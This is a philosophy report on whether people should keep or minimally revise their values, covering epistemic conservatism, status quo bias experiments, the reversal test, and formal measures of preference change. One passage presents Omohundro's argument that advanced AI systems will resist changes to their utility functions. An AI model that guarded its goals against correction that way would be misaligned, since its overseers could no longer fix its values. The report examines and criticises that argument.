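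McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, answers both objections by conceding a good deal. His main example is a man who believes that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War. The man got the idea from his six-year-old son, whom he had good reason to doubt, but he has forgotten where it came from. The belief is false and he should never have formed it. Yet it now seems to him just like everything else he remembers about ancient history, and it would be odd to give it up while keeping the rest. McGrath concludes that the man is rational to keep it.

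On the version McGrath ends up defending, holding a belief supports it only if the person

1. has no defeater for it,
2. lacks the materials from which to construct one, and
3. has no special information about her past evidence.

Someone who has just reasoned that red is "due" at roulette fails the second condition, because a little thought would show him his mistake. Gottlob Frege met it when he accepted the axiom of his logical system that Bertrand Russell later showed to be contradictory. Frege's other beliefs were enough to refute the axiom, but seeing how took brilliance. The third condition prevents the extra boost. If Ruth remembers why she came to believe in desert, she should weigh those reasons, and her having held the belief adds nothing to them.

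For values, the second condition is likely to be the most contested. A merchant in a slave-trading port might never have doubted that his business is respectable, even though he has seen the ships. Perhaps he needed only ordinary attention to see what was wrong, or perhaps, in that town, it took someone exceptional. On McGrath's view, whether he is rational depends on which of these is true, and people who share a value are poor judges of how obvious the objections to it are.

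A referee put another difficulty to McGrath. A man has several times seen his brother-in-law with an unfamiliar woman. He concludes that they are having an affair, then takes a pill that erases his memory of what he saw. On McGrath's view, the man's holding the belief now supports it, though it didn't before. McGrath admits that this is counterintuitive, but replies that the man has lost other things worth having, such as knowledge. People easily forget the unflattering origins of their values without taking a pill, and it would be strange if a prejudice gained support when the person who held it forgot that she had learned it from a bitter uncle.

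Foley's conversion objection has little force against tastes. Someone who can't decide between two equally good wallpapers, picks the green one and prefers green from then on has done nothing wrong. The objection is much stronger against moral values, because coming to believe in revenge does not make it even slightly more justified.

### Evidence about where a value came from

David Christensen argued in 1994 that we don't need conservatism to explain why it can be reasonable to keep a belief after forgetting the evidence for it. He believes that India has more people than the United States, and it is reasonable for him to go on believing it even though he can't say where he learned it. If he tossed a coin and, without looking, decided to believe that it landed tails, he couldn't cite any grounds for that belief either, but it would be unreasonable to keep it. If holding a belief were what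 mattered, it should be equally reasonable to keep both. Christensen explains the difference by what else he believes. He has reason to think that he learned about India from a reliable source and that someone would have corrected him by now if he were wrong, but he has no similar reason to trust his belief about the coin.

Vahid objects that the cases aren't parallel, because the coin belief never had any evidence, while in the India case Christensen has forgotten only who told him. This is true, but it supports Christensen as much as it undermines him, because what he still knows about his source justifies the belief.

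Daniel Coren doubts whether people can have a belief unconnected to anything else they remember or believe, and so whether anyone can test generation conservatism. Holtrop replies in *Epistemic Conservatism beyond mere belief* that conservatives don't need such "bare" beliefs, and that we should judge their view by how well it fits firm intuitions about holding beliefs. Christensen's coin is still a problem by that standard.

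His argument is stronger for values than for facts. Christensen could look up the population of India, and he knows roughly how often things he learned that way have turned out to be true. If Ruth wants a similar record for the values she learned from her father, she can judge which of them turned out well only by her present values, many of which also came from him. Where a value rests on a factual claim or serves a further end, as the strict father's did, she can still check that part. For the rest, she has much weaker evidence than Christensen has about India.

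*Conservatism, Basic Beliefs, and the Diachronic and Social Nature of Epistemic Justification* (2006) bases its case for keeping basic beliefs on the way communities correct one another's beliefs over time. Communities criticise and change their moral views too. But to call those changes corrections, rather than changes of fashion, someone has to judge the new views better than the old, which raises the same difficulty Ruth had with her father's values.

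Another of Christensen's arguments becomes weaker. He imagines an amateur with many opinions about fish who meets an ichthyologist. The amateur has a device that will find a point on which they disagree and replace his belief with hers. Christensen thinks the amateur should use it, and infers that an opinion deserves no special standing just for being one's own. McGrath replies that using the device is an action, like asking the ichthyologist a question. The amateur may have good reason to ask and still be rational to hold his opinion until he hears the answer. The example is harder even to set up for values. The amateur can recognise an expert on fish by her training, without sharing her opinions, but Ruth could hardly identify an expert on desert without already relying on some view about desert.

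McGrath adds that his conservatism isn't favouritism, because it can rest on a presumption that beliefs in general are well formed, whoever holds them. If the same presumption covers values, Ruth has to extend it to the colleague who has always thought that nobody deserves to suffer, so it gives her no reason to favour her own view over the colleague's.

### Coherence without credibility

Ruth might reply that her belief in desert may be justified by its fit with her views about blame, gratitude and fair wages. Richard Brandt rejected that kind of defence in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), where he criticised reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting moral principles and judgements about cases until they agree. A novel can be coherent without being true, and Brandt argued that coherence can strengthen a set of convictions only if some of them are already credible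 for some reason beyond the fact that a person has them.

The point is easiest to see with witnesses. Suppose that *n* independent witnesses report the same thing, and that each report is *L* times as likely if the thing happened as if it didn't. Then

odds after hearing them = Lⁿ × odds before.

If each witness is twice as likely to make a report when it is true as when it is false (L = 2), five independent witnesses multiply the odds by 32. If the report is equally likely either way (L = 1), even a thousand witnesses leave the odds unchanged. Convictions that come from a single upbringing aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

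Generation conservatism would answer Brandt if it were true, because every conviction would then have a little justification simply by being held. But Brandt wanted a reason to accept that claim. Perception supplies such a reason for beliefs about the weather or the furniture. For values, the most likely candidates are feelings of obligation, and Quine's complaint that those depend on background and training applies fully here. Brandt's objection therefore has more force against values than a similar objection would have against ordinary factual beliefs.

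### Whether past attitudes bind

Brian Hedden goes further in *Reasons without Persons* (2015). On his "time-slice" view, what it is rational for someone to think at a given moment depends only on her state at that moment. Her earlier attitudes matter only as evidence, as another person's would. He argues partly from puzzles about personal identity, such as a person who splits into two. It would be odd if we had to settle which one is the original before saying what either should believe. He also thinks rationality should depend on what a person has access to now, which may not include her past.

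If Hedden's time-slice view is right, Ruth's twenty years of conviction give her no reason to keep it. Generation conservatism could still be true, since she holds the conviction *now*. Declan Smithies, for instance, combines it with the claim that only present mental states justify. Hedden's view is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks Ruth owes her earlier self some loyalty.

Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that people whose evidence about where they are in the world gets worse over time should keep the beliefs their earlier evidence supported. Otherwise their beliefs would foreseeably become less accurate, and a bettor could offer them a series of bets that together guaranteed them a loss. The accuracy argument applies to values only if there is something for values to be accurate about.

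Abelard Podgorski's reply in "Dynamic Conservatism" (2016) avoids that question. He accepts that merely having a belief does nothing to justify it, but he thinks the norms of rational belief govern processes rather than states, in particular the process of considering whether something is true. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he holds that nobody has to reopen a question without a positive reason. Reopening it may be worthwhile if the answer matters or the person's evidence has improved, and is less worthwhile if her evidence has deteriorated since she last thought about it or the effort would be large. Until she has a reason to reconsider, she may keep a belief even if her present evidence wouldn't support it.

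Podgorski's view works well for values because it doesn't require a track record or give a value extra weight for being one's own. It also avoids a danger that Roger White sees in some arguments for conservatism. White argues that if a person should trust her own perspective, changing her mind will look to her like falling into error, so she has a reason to avoid anything that might change it. The temptation to do so is greater with values, since Ruth may see a future self who no longer believes in desert as someone who has gone soft. Podgorski's view lets her leave a question closed for now, but gives her no reason to avoid evidence that would reopen it.

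Podgorski concedes that his view offers no help to someone who reconsiders a belief, finds no evidence of how she came by it, and reaffirms it anyway. Ruth is close to that position. She has a contradiction to remove, people's freedom depends on her answer, and she knows more about the causes of crime than when she last thought about desert. On his account, she has good reason to reopen all four statements on her list, and after that her twenty years of conviction count only as evidence of how she reached it. But she has no such reason to reopen her views on promises, friendship or the care of animals, so she may leave those as they are.

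## Whether stable values are worth having

Ruth may have practical reasons to change her values as little as she can, even if twenty years of conviction are no sign that she is right about desert. A tenant can sensibly stay in a flat that is no better than the one next door, because moving takes time and money and all her friends know the address. Grüne-Yanoff's arguments from the effort of changing preferences and from the need for stable ones are also practical, and neither depends on the old preferences being correct.

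### What a revision costs

Someone who changes one preference has to work out which others must change with it, and Grüne-Yanoff thinks this work grows quickly with the number of adjustments. Making the changes is often harder. People may accept that they should give up an appetite, a sexual desire or an addiction, yet find that it influences what they do long afterwards.

The effort of working things out is a reason to make a small repair, but not to search for the smallest one. The student with three careers to rank had only six rankings to compare. With ten careers she would have 3,628,800, and finding the one closest to her old preferences could take far more effort than finding one she could live with. If she wants to save effort, she should stop at the first tolerable repair.

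How hard it is to carry a change through depends less on how many preferences change than on which ones. A smoker will probably find it easier to give up twenty opinions about architecture than to give up cigarettes. So this argument supports *easy* revisions, which can be large if the person holds most of the affected preferences only weakly.

Grüne-Yanoff also ranks conservatism below consistency and below accepting the new preference, so a person tries to avoid unnecessary changes only after securing both. It is hard to see why saving effort should always come last. If the student has no chance of getting into law school, her circular preferences may never cause her any trouble, and the easiest thing to do is leave them alone.

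Over a lifetime, the cheapest revision may be a large one. Suppose that a small repair costs *k* and leaves some friction behind, costing *f* a year, because awkward cases keep reopening the question. A thorough revision costs *K* and leaves no friction. Over *T* years the small repair costs k + fT in total, so the thorough revision is cheaper if

T > (K − k) / f.

Suppose a small repair would take Ruth two weeks of hard thinking plus a week every year afterwards, while rethinking punishment from the beginning would take her twelve weeks. On these invented figures, the thorough revision takes less time in total after ten years. She should therefore do the rethinking now if she has fifteen years left as a magistrate, but make the small repair if she retires in three.

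*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) similarly argues that if human intelligence were enhanced, society would have to adjust once, but the benefits would be permanent. The comparison favours large changes of value less than it seems to, because a newly rebuilt set of values may contain conflicts that nobody has noticed. In that case *f* is the difference between two kinds of friction, and it could be negative.

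### Plans and personal identity

Grüne-Yanoff's other argument is that most people make long-range plans and regularly check them against their current preferences, so if those preferences keep changing for no good reason, the plans keep failing the check. Suppose a ten-year plan depends on one preference, which has a chance *p* of reversing each year. The chance that the preference lasts until the plan is complete is (1 − p)¹⁰, about 60 per cent if p is 0.05 and 11 per cent if p is 0.2.

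This is a strong argument for stability in the preferences that a plan depends on, but not in other preferences. A medical student can switch from jazz to opera without endangering her degree. Planners also don't need their preferences to stay the same if they can predict the changes. A couple who expect to lose interest in nightlife by forty can start saving for a house in the country while they still go out every weekend.

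For planning, it also matters more that changes of values are rare than that they are small. A series of small changes, each leaving a problem that leads to the next, could upset a person's plans every year, whereas one large change would upset them once.

Grüne-Yanoff argues that preferences are part of what makes someone the person she is, so *to the extent that* personal identity is valuable in itself, she should not destabilise it unnecessarily. At most, this is a reason to keep the values that are central to who she is, since few people would think they had lost part of themselves by coming to prefer the Chinese restaurant.

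Bostrom and Ord discuss the related worry that a radical enough enhancement could turn someone into a different person, which might be bad for the original person. They point out that children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. Perhaps adults could also keep developing until they became rather different people.

Growing up is a good counterexample to the claim that a great change in a person is always a loss. But children change over many years and stay mostly the same from one stage to the next. A man who wakes from a brain injury with new loyalties may have changed no more than he did between the ages of five and twenty-five, yet his wife might reasonably say that she has lost him. Whether a change is a loss seems to depend on how much of the person survives each step, as with Neurath's boat.

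### Judging a change by present values

A different argument for stability applies to any agent that looks ahead. If I care about something now and expect to stop caring about it, I should also expect to do less for it in future, which is a loss by my present values.

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made this argument about artificial agents. He claimed that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better outcomes. He called this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

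To see why he expected it, let *v* be the utility function an agent has now and *w* one that it might have instead. Let a(v) be the option it would choose under v, and a(w) the option it would choose under w, from the same set of options. Since a(v) is by definition the option with the highest score under v,

v(a(v)) ≥ v(a(w)).

Switching from v to w is never a gain as judged by v, and it is a loss whenever w would lead the agent to choose something that scores lower under v. A machine that values only paperclips will predict that there will be fewer paperclips if someone makes it value staples instead.

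Omohundro allowed that some exceptional systems will want to modify their utility functions. Exceptions are easy to construct if other people respond to what an agent values. For example, a shopkeeper who cares only about money would pay off a gang that threatened to smash his windows. If he could make himself so proud that he would rather lose the shop than pay, and the gang knew it, they might leave him alone and he would end up richer. The formula doesn't apply to him because his options depend on his values.

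Many people are also exceptions because they have values about their own values. A woman who is ashamed of her envy would count losing it as a gain by her present standards, even though it would change what she wants.

The argument's main limit appears if we exchange the two letters:

w(a(w)) ≥ w(a(v)).

Once the agent has switched to w, it will judge switching back to be a loss. The inequality holds whatever v and w are, so it protects cruel values just as much as kind ones. The gangster who prizes loyalty and despises outsiders can correctly predict that he would do less for the gang if he became gentler, and he will count this against changing. His prediction explains why he resists the change, but it doesn't show that he is right to resist it.

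The argument also applies poorly to the people who most need advice about revision, because it assumes that an agent has a single consistent set of values by which to judge the change. Ruth doesn't have one, since she believes both that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that nobody deserves to suffer for what did not ultimately come from them. Giving up on desert would be a loss by the first belief, because burglars would get less than they deserve, but a gain by the second.

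Even for someone with consistent values, the size of the loss may have little to do with the size of the change. If the student swaps the top two careers in a ranking of ten, she may spend her life in a different job, but if she reverses the order of the bottom eight, she will probably never notice.

### Experiments on status quo bias

Psychologists and economists have found that people tend to favour an option because it is the existing one, which they call status quo bias. If the practical arguments only partly support small changes, this bias might also explain why small changes appeal to people.

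The classic demonstration is Samuelson and Zeckhauser's *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave 486 students, mostly first-year MBA students, questionnaires containing a series of imaginary decisions. In one, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and must choose between investing it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students read a neutral version, in which the inheritance was in cash. Others read that a significant part of it was already in one of the four investments, and that the tax and broker's fees for moving it would be insignificant. No student saw more than one version of a question.

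In the neutral version, 32 per cent chose municipal bonds. When the uncle had already invested in them, the figure rose to 47 per cent, and when he had invested in something else, it fell to 21 per cent. Some of these groups were small (only 19 students read the version with the bonds already in place), so the pooled results are more informative. Write N for the share of students who choose an option in the neutral version. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that these equations fitted their data best:

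- share choosing it when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N
- share choosing it when something else is the status quo = 0.83N

If two options are equally popular in the neutral version, making one of them the status quo gives it a lead of about 59 to 41. The equations also imply that this advantage shrinks as an option's popularity in the neutral version rises, from about 17 percentage points for an option almost nobody would choose to almost nothing for one almost everybody would choose.

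In another question, students played a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and its farmers during a drought. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000.

The evidence was more mixed when the students had created the status quo themselves. They chose a fleet of aircraft for an airline and later chose again under a different economic forecast. Only two of the four versions of this task showed a significant pull towards the first choice. This weakens the case for extending the results to values, since people usually do more to form their values than to choose a great-uncle's investments.

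Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real decisions. Among Harvard employees aged 52 to 61, half of those who had first enrolled in a health plan before 1980 were in the long-established Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, compared with about a quarter of new enrollees of the same age. Only about 3 per cent of employees changed plans in a typical year. Some of those who stayed may have had a good reason, such as keeping a doctor they trusted, so these figures are weaker evidence of a mistake than the questionnaires.

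Samuelson and Zeckhauser consider several reasons why favouring the status quo could be rational. Changing may take money or effort, the alternatives may be uncertain, or someone who has forgotten her original analysis may reasonably presume that it was sound. These reasons are close to Grüne-Yanoff's arguments, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser conclude that these reasons can't explain most of the questionnaire results, because the questions either ruled out such difficulties or gave no reason to expect them. People can evidently favour the status quo even without a practical reason to do so.

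None of the students had to revise a value, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about Ruth. Still, they give her a reason to distrust the mere feeling that a small repair is wiser than a large one, because she might feel that way whether or not she had anything to gain from the small repair. She would do better to estimate the drawbacks of each.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed a test to detect status quo bias in judgements about what would be good or bad overall. Someone who opposes a change applies it as follows:

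1. She identifies the quantity that the proposal would change, such as the average level of human intelligence.
2. She imagines changing the same quantity in the opposite direction.
3. If she thinks that this would also be bad, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels just above and below it.
4. If she can't, she has reason to suspect that she suffers from status quo bias.

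The third step assumes that a quantity can usually take a wide range of values, only a few of which will be better than their neighbours on both sides. Without a good explanation, it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of those few. Human height has such an explanation, because clothes, buildings and vehicles all suit people of the present height, and making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit.

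To apply the test to values, suppose Tom gives a tenth of his income to charity, and a friend urges him to care more about strangers relative to his own family. Tom thinks it would be worse to care either more or less about strangers than he does now. He then has to explain why his present level of concern is just right, and the fact that his parents gave a tenth doesn't explain it.

Tom can reply that his present level of concern for strangers is better than the levels on either side, judged by that present level. If he cared more, he would give away more than he now thinks right, and if he cared less, he would give away too little. This reply isn't available in Bostrom and Ord's own example. It is true, but it follows from the inequality behind Omohundro's argument, and anyone, including a miser, could say the same of their own level of concern. To learn something from the test, Tom has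 to judge his concern for strangers by his other values. He might ask how much his children need, or whether he would admire someone who gave twice as much.

Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* partly avoids this problem. In their story, a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and people use a permanent gene therapy to keep their intelligence at its old level. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than before unless they prevent it. Hardly anyone would think they should add more poison. If they shouldn't, then greater intelligence would be an improvement, and people had reason to want the therapy even without the poison.

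Suppose a long illness makes Tom more self-absorbed. He notices and starts volunteering at a hostel, which brings his concern for strangers back to its old level. If he keeps volunteering after the illness ends, he will come to care about strangers more than he ever did. If it strikes him as absurd to stop just to remain as he was, he has a reason to think that caring more would have been an improvement all along. He makes this judgement while his concern is still at its original level, so he can't dismiss it as the opinion of someone whose values have already changed. He could still object that he now has friends at the hostel, which gives him a new reason to keep volunteering.

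*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* objects more generally that people's settled ways of deciding may embody wisdom nobody has identified, so the lack of a stated reason is not indisputable evidence of a mistake. Bostrom and Ord, however, claim only that failing their test is grounds for suspicion. The objection has some force where a practice has survived much trial and error, but it could also be used to excuse any old prejudice.

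The reversal test has less force against the maxim of minimal mutilation than against refusing to change at all. Ruth can't stay where she is without contradicting herself. If she chooses the smallest repair that removes the contradiction, she can easily explain why she doesn't change less, because a smaller change wouldn't work. She still needs to explain why she doesn't change *more*, and the obvious explanation is that further change has disadvantages. Bostrom and Ord add that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely to contain one that is better than its neighbours.

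### Cherishing what already exists

Some philosophers deny that a bias towards what exists is always an error. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. Suppose a developer offers to pull down a village's plain old chapel and build a finer one in its place. Someone who cared only about how much value the village contained would accept, but many people would feel they had a reason to keep the old one.

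Cohen describes two ways of valuing a thing that go beyond the amount of value in it. The villagers may value the chapel as the particular valuable thing it is. They may also value it for their own relation to it, perhaps because they were married there. He adds, more briefly, that people must accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to suit themselves. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes, the bias is not absolute, so a good enough replacement could still outweigh it.

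Critics have asked whether such cases need a special conservative principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who wants to maximise value can count the chapel's history as part of its value. The new building would then be finer but not more valuable, because a new chapel cannot be three hundred years old. Sass adds that we may still have stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to promote them. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) likewise argues that judgements about Cohen's cases fit standard views of value equally well, but offers a new case meant to favour him. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) traces the reason for conserving a thing directly to certain of its features, without defending status quo bias.

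Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses Cohen's idea to argue that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. He defines the bias as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo, which leaves open whether the disposition is a mistake. He argues that if all our reasons ultimately come from our own preferences, it is hard to show that the disposition is a mistake, because a person could know all the relevant facts and still prefer the existing option. Critics could insist that she ignore which option is the status quo, but they would then be assuming what they need to prove.

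If reasons instead come from features of the outcomes themselves, Nebel thinks Cohen may supply the reason we need. The villagers' reason to keep the chapel is that it is valuable and already exists. They wouldn't have that reason if it were only an architect's drawing. Nebel does not claim that being the status quo is enough by itself, since people need not cherish an ugly bus shelter just because it exists.

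Cohen and Nebel discuss attachment to valuable things, which is different from keeping one's existing values. A person can do either without the other. A property developer who has always preferred new buildings would have to change his values a great deal, and come to love old buildings, to become a conservative in Cohen's sense. If he never changes, his values will be stable, but he will demolish the old buildings he buys.

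A value might itself be one of the valuable things that already exist. A daughter who inherits her family's habit of welcoming strangers to its table, kept up for four generations, might cherish that hospitality as her family's own and decline to exchange it for a slightly better form of generosity. That seems reasonable, but Cohen's bias protects only what is valuable, so she first has to judge that hospitality is good. Ruth can't defend her belief in desert this way, because she still has to decide whether it is worth having.

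Favouring the status quo can even make someone's preferences less stable. Nebel also discusses whether it can be rational for preferences to change with the status quo. A woman might prefer Leeds to York while she lives in Leeds, then prefer York as soon as her job moves her there. This may be a healthy adjustment to her new life, or it may be sour grapes, where she thinks less of Leeds because she can no longer live there. Either way, she has to reverse her preference between the cities to keep favouring the one she lives in.

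## Measuring how much a set of preferences has changed

Someone who wants to change her values as little as possible needs a way to tell a smaller change from a larger one. Quine gave up looking for a general way to do this with beliefs. Preferences are easier in one respect, because if a person ranks a fixed list of options, we can calculate how far her old ranking is from each possible new one. But there are several ways to calculate this distance, and which revision is smallest sometimes depends on which one we use.

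Most work on measuring preference change uses tiny examples. In one, a diner ranks Afghan (A), Bangladeshi (B) and Chinese (C) restaurants in that order, then comes to prefer C to A. Leaving ties aside, her new ranking can be B-C-A, C-A-B or C-B-A, with the best option first. Her choice of restaurant matters little, but the arithmetic would be the same if A, B and C were three careers or three ways of dealing with a burglar.

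### Hansson's model

In 1995 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson published a model of preference change that uses the method of AGM theory. As Grüne-Yanoff describes it, a person accepts the new preference and then adjusts her others to make the whole set consistent. Of the possible consistent sets, she chooses the one most similar to what she had before.

To make "similar" exact, Hansson treats a ranking as a set of ordered pairs. If AB stands for "A over B", the diner's old ranking is {AB, BC, AC}, and the three candidates are:

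- B-C-A = {BC, BA, CA}
- C-A-B = {AB, CB, CA}
- C-B-A = {CB, BA, CA}

The difference between two rankings consists of the pairs that appear in one but not in the other. Between the old ranking and B-C-A, these are AB, BA, AC and CA. Each reversed preference adds two pairs, one that the diner loses and one that she gains. Grüne-Yanoff's figures of 4, 4 and 6 for the three candidates are therefore double the pairwise distance, which counts each reversal once and is 2 for B-C-A, 2 for C-A-B and 3 for C-B-A. The model rules out C-B-A and leaves the other two tied.

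Hansson's rule allows measures other than a simple count of differences. It gives each set of differences a number, and requires only that a set get a higher number than any smaller set it contains. A diner who cares a great deal about ranking A over B could make its reversal count ten times as much as any other. This can break the tie, but C-B-A is further from the old ranking than B-C-A whatever weights she chooses, because it reverses everything that B-C-A does and B over C as well.

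Hansson also lets a person name options about which she is readier to change her mind. The model then protects her preferences among the remaining options first. If the diner names the Chinese restaurant, the only preference that doesn't involve it is A over B, so she keeps that and the answer is C-A-B. If she names the Afghan restaurant, she keeps B over C, and the answer is B-C-A. It makes sense to ask her for this, because her preference for C over A doesn't show whether she now thinks better of the Chinese restaurant or worse of the Afghan one. The tie therefore comes from missing information, not from a fault in the measure. Grüne-Yanoff points out that the model still can't represent some useful information, such as a rule that if she gives up A over B, she must also give up B over C.

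Strictly, Hansson represents a person's preferences as a set of rankings, and the person holds a preference only if every ranking contains it. This lets him describe someone who remembers liking one of two hotels better than the hostel but can't remember which hotel.

A bigger limitation is that Hansson's model contains no beliefs. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, describe someone who prefers fish to meat because she thinks avoiding meat will lower her cholesterol. If she learns that it won't, she loses her reason for preferring fish. The model determines what else must change once she prefers meat, but it can't link that new preference to what she learned.

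### Bradley's rule

The decision theorist Richard Bradley uses numbers instead of pairs. In his model, a person has a degree of belief in each proposition and a desirability for it, which measures how much she wants it to be true. His paper *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) examines the claim that fixed and universal tastes are enough to explain people's choices. It compares three models. In the first, preferences change only because of new information. In the second, prior beliefs can change as well. The third, called generalised conditioning, is more general and also allows a person's basic desires to change.

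If her beliefs stay the same, the rule for generalised conditioning is

v*(X) = v(X) + Σ [v*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p(Aᵢ | X).

Here v is the old desirability and v* the new one. Exactly one of the possibilities Aᵢ will come true, and p(Aᵢ | X) is the probability of Aᵢ if X is true. To find the new desirability of X, she multiplies the change in each Aᵢ's desirability by p(Aᵢ | X) and adds the results to X's old desirability.

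Suppose the diner lets a friend choose the restaurant, and the friend has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the Afghan, 30 per cent the Bangladeshi and 20 per cent the Chinese. If her value for the Chinese rises from 1 to 4 and the other two stay the same, the value of letting the friend choose rises by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The rule assumes that her preferences *given* a particular restaurant haven't changed, so if she preferred the window table at the Chinese to the one by the kitchen, she still does.

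The rule doesn't help her decide where the Bangladeshi restaurant now belongs. If X is "eating at the Bangladeshi", the probability of B given X is 1 and that of each other restaurant is 0, so the formula reduces to v*(B) = v*(B), which doesn't give her a number. She has to supply new values for all three restaurants before she can apply the rule, and choosing those values was her original problem. The rule allows her to start from any of the orders B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A.

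Grüne-Yanoff also cites Bradley's result that generalised conditioning can represent *any* change from one set of beliefs and desirabilities to another. This makes it useful for describing changes of mind, but it also means that the rule can't favour small changes, since it allows changes of any size.

Bradley was answering a different question, about how a change in the value of some outcomes affects the value of uncertain prospects that might lead to them. Hansson's model can't be used to answer it. A person could reasonably use both, first choosing a new ranking by Hansson's method and then using Bradley's rule to work out what follows for her plans. Grüne-Yanoff ends by suggesting that Bayesians like Bradley develop their own measure of similarity.

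### Three measures of the same change

Grüne-Yanoff begins that work himself with two measures that apply to values instead of pairs. The diner's old ranking could have the values A = 3, B = 2 and C = 1.

One measure counts how many options need a new value. She can reach B-C-A or C-A-B by changing one value, either lowering A from 3 to 0 or raising C from 1 to 4. To reach C-B-A, she has to change two values, because no single change can put C first and B second.

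The other measure adds up how much each restaurant's value changes. Grüne-Yanoff first puts the new values back on the old scale, so the best restaurant gets 3 and the worst gets 1. To reach B-C-A, the diner lowers A by 2 and raises B and C by 1 each, for a total change of 4.

| New ranking | Pairs reversed | Values reassigned | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-C-A | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C-A-B | 2 | 1 | 4 |
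| C-B-A | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Grüne-Yanoff's paper contains a slip here. For the ranking in which C comes between B and A, he prints the values C = 3, B = 2 and A = 1, which belong to C-B-A, and he also numbers the rankings differently in different places. The correct values for B-C-A are B = 3, C = 2 and A = 1. They give the same total, so his conclusion that the total shift is tied survives. (He divides each total by 6, which turns 4 into two thirds.)

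The three candidate orderings also tie when the values are unevenly spaced. Suppose A, B and C start with values x, y and z, from highest to lowest, and the diner reassigns the same three values. To reach B-C-A, A falls by x − z, B rises by x − y and C rises by y − z, for a total of 2(x − z). C-A-B gives the same total. To reach C-B-A, A and C swap values and B keeps its own, so the total is again 2(x − z).

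Grüne-Yanoff counts this against the measure because it seems obvious to him that C-B-A is the larger revision. He asks why someone would give up all of her old preferences when she could keep one. The question is fair, but in asking it he already assumes that we should be counting preferences.

### Squaring the shifts

Another possibility is to square each shift before adding, as statisticians do when they fit a line to data. One long shift then counts for more than two short shifts of the same total length. Grüne-Yanoff mentions the closely related Euclidean distance but does not apply it, and the calculation that follows is original to this report.

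Let a, b and c be the new values of the three restaurants. The diner makes

(a − 3)² + (b − 2)² + (c − 1)²

as small as she can, on condition that C beats A by at least a small margin m, so that c ≥ a + m. The condition doesn't mention B, so B stays at 2. A and C have to pass each other, and because of the squaring, the cheapest way is for each to go half the distance. The only solution is

a = 2 − m/2, b = 2, c = 2 + m/2.

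If m is 0.1, the new values are 1.95, 2 and 2.05, and the squares of the changes add up to 2.205. Lowering A alone to 0.9 would have given a sum of 4.41. The diner's new ranking is C-B-A, so the smallest possible change in this sense has reversed every preference she had.

Now suppose the old values were 10, 9 and 1, because she loved both the Afghan and the Bangladeshi restaurants and disliked the Chinese one. A and C both move to about 5.5, B stays at 9, and the new ranking is B-C-A. In general, the new ranking is C-B-A only if B's old value is less than m/2 from the midpoint between the old values of A and C. If the margin is small, that would be a coincidence for someone whose numbers really measure how much she likes each restaurant. But it always happens to someone who knows only that she ranks A over B over C and writes down 3, 2 and 1 for convenience.

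The result also depends on allowing the new values to be nearly equal. The diner ends up almost indifferent between the three restaurants, so her new preferences are faint, and it is debatable whether that counts as a large change. If she had to assign the values 3, 2 and 1 again, the squared shifts would add up to 6 for B-C-A, 6 for C-A-B and 8 for C-B-A, which would then be the largest change of the three. So before using squared shifts, one should decide whether her numbers describe how much she likes each restaurant or only how she ranks them.

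### A fourth restaurant

Grüne-Yanoff next adds a fourth option, D, which the diner ranks last, and gives the old ranking the values 4, 3, 2 and 1. When she comes to prefer C to A, she can choose from twelve rankings. These six are enough to show how the measures differ:

| New ranking | Pairs reversed | Values reassigned | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-A-B-D | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B-C-A-D | 2 | 1 | 4 |
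| C-B-A-D | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B-C-D-A | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C-D-A-B | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| D-B-C-A | 5 | 2 | 6 |

C-A-B-D and B-C-A-D are among the closest to the old ranking by all three measures. Counting reassigned values also puts B-C-D-A among the closest, because only A has moved. But A has fallen from first to last, passing D, although nothing in the conflict gave the diner a reason to change her mind about A and D. Adding up the shifts excludes B-C-D-A and includes C-B-A-D, where A and C have swapped places. If she minimises squared shifts with a small margin and lets the values move freely, C-B-A-D is the only answer, because B is again exactly halfway between A and C.

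The two measures rank the last two rows in opposite orders. D-B-C-A swaps the first option with the last and reverses five of the six pairs, while C-D-A-B reverses only four. But C-D-A-B moves every option two places, so its total shift is larger.

We can settle part of this disagreement without choosing a measure. Any ranking with C above A reverses A over C. It must also reverse either A over B or B over C, since keeping both would put A back above C. C-A-B-D and B-C-A-D each make only two reversals, and each of the other ten rankings makes all the reversals of one of these two and at least one more. Hansson's rule therefore selects one or both of them, whatever weights the diner gives to her preferences. It doesn't select B-C-D-A or C-B-A-D, because each includes a reversal that she could have avoided without making any other.

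### What each measure assumes about cost

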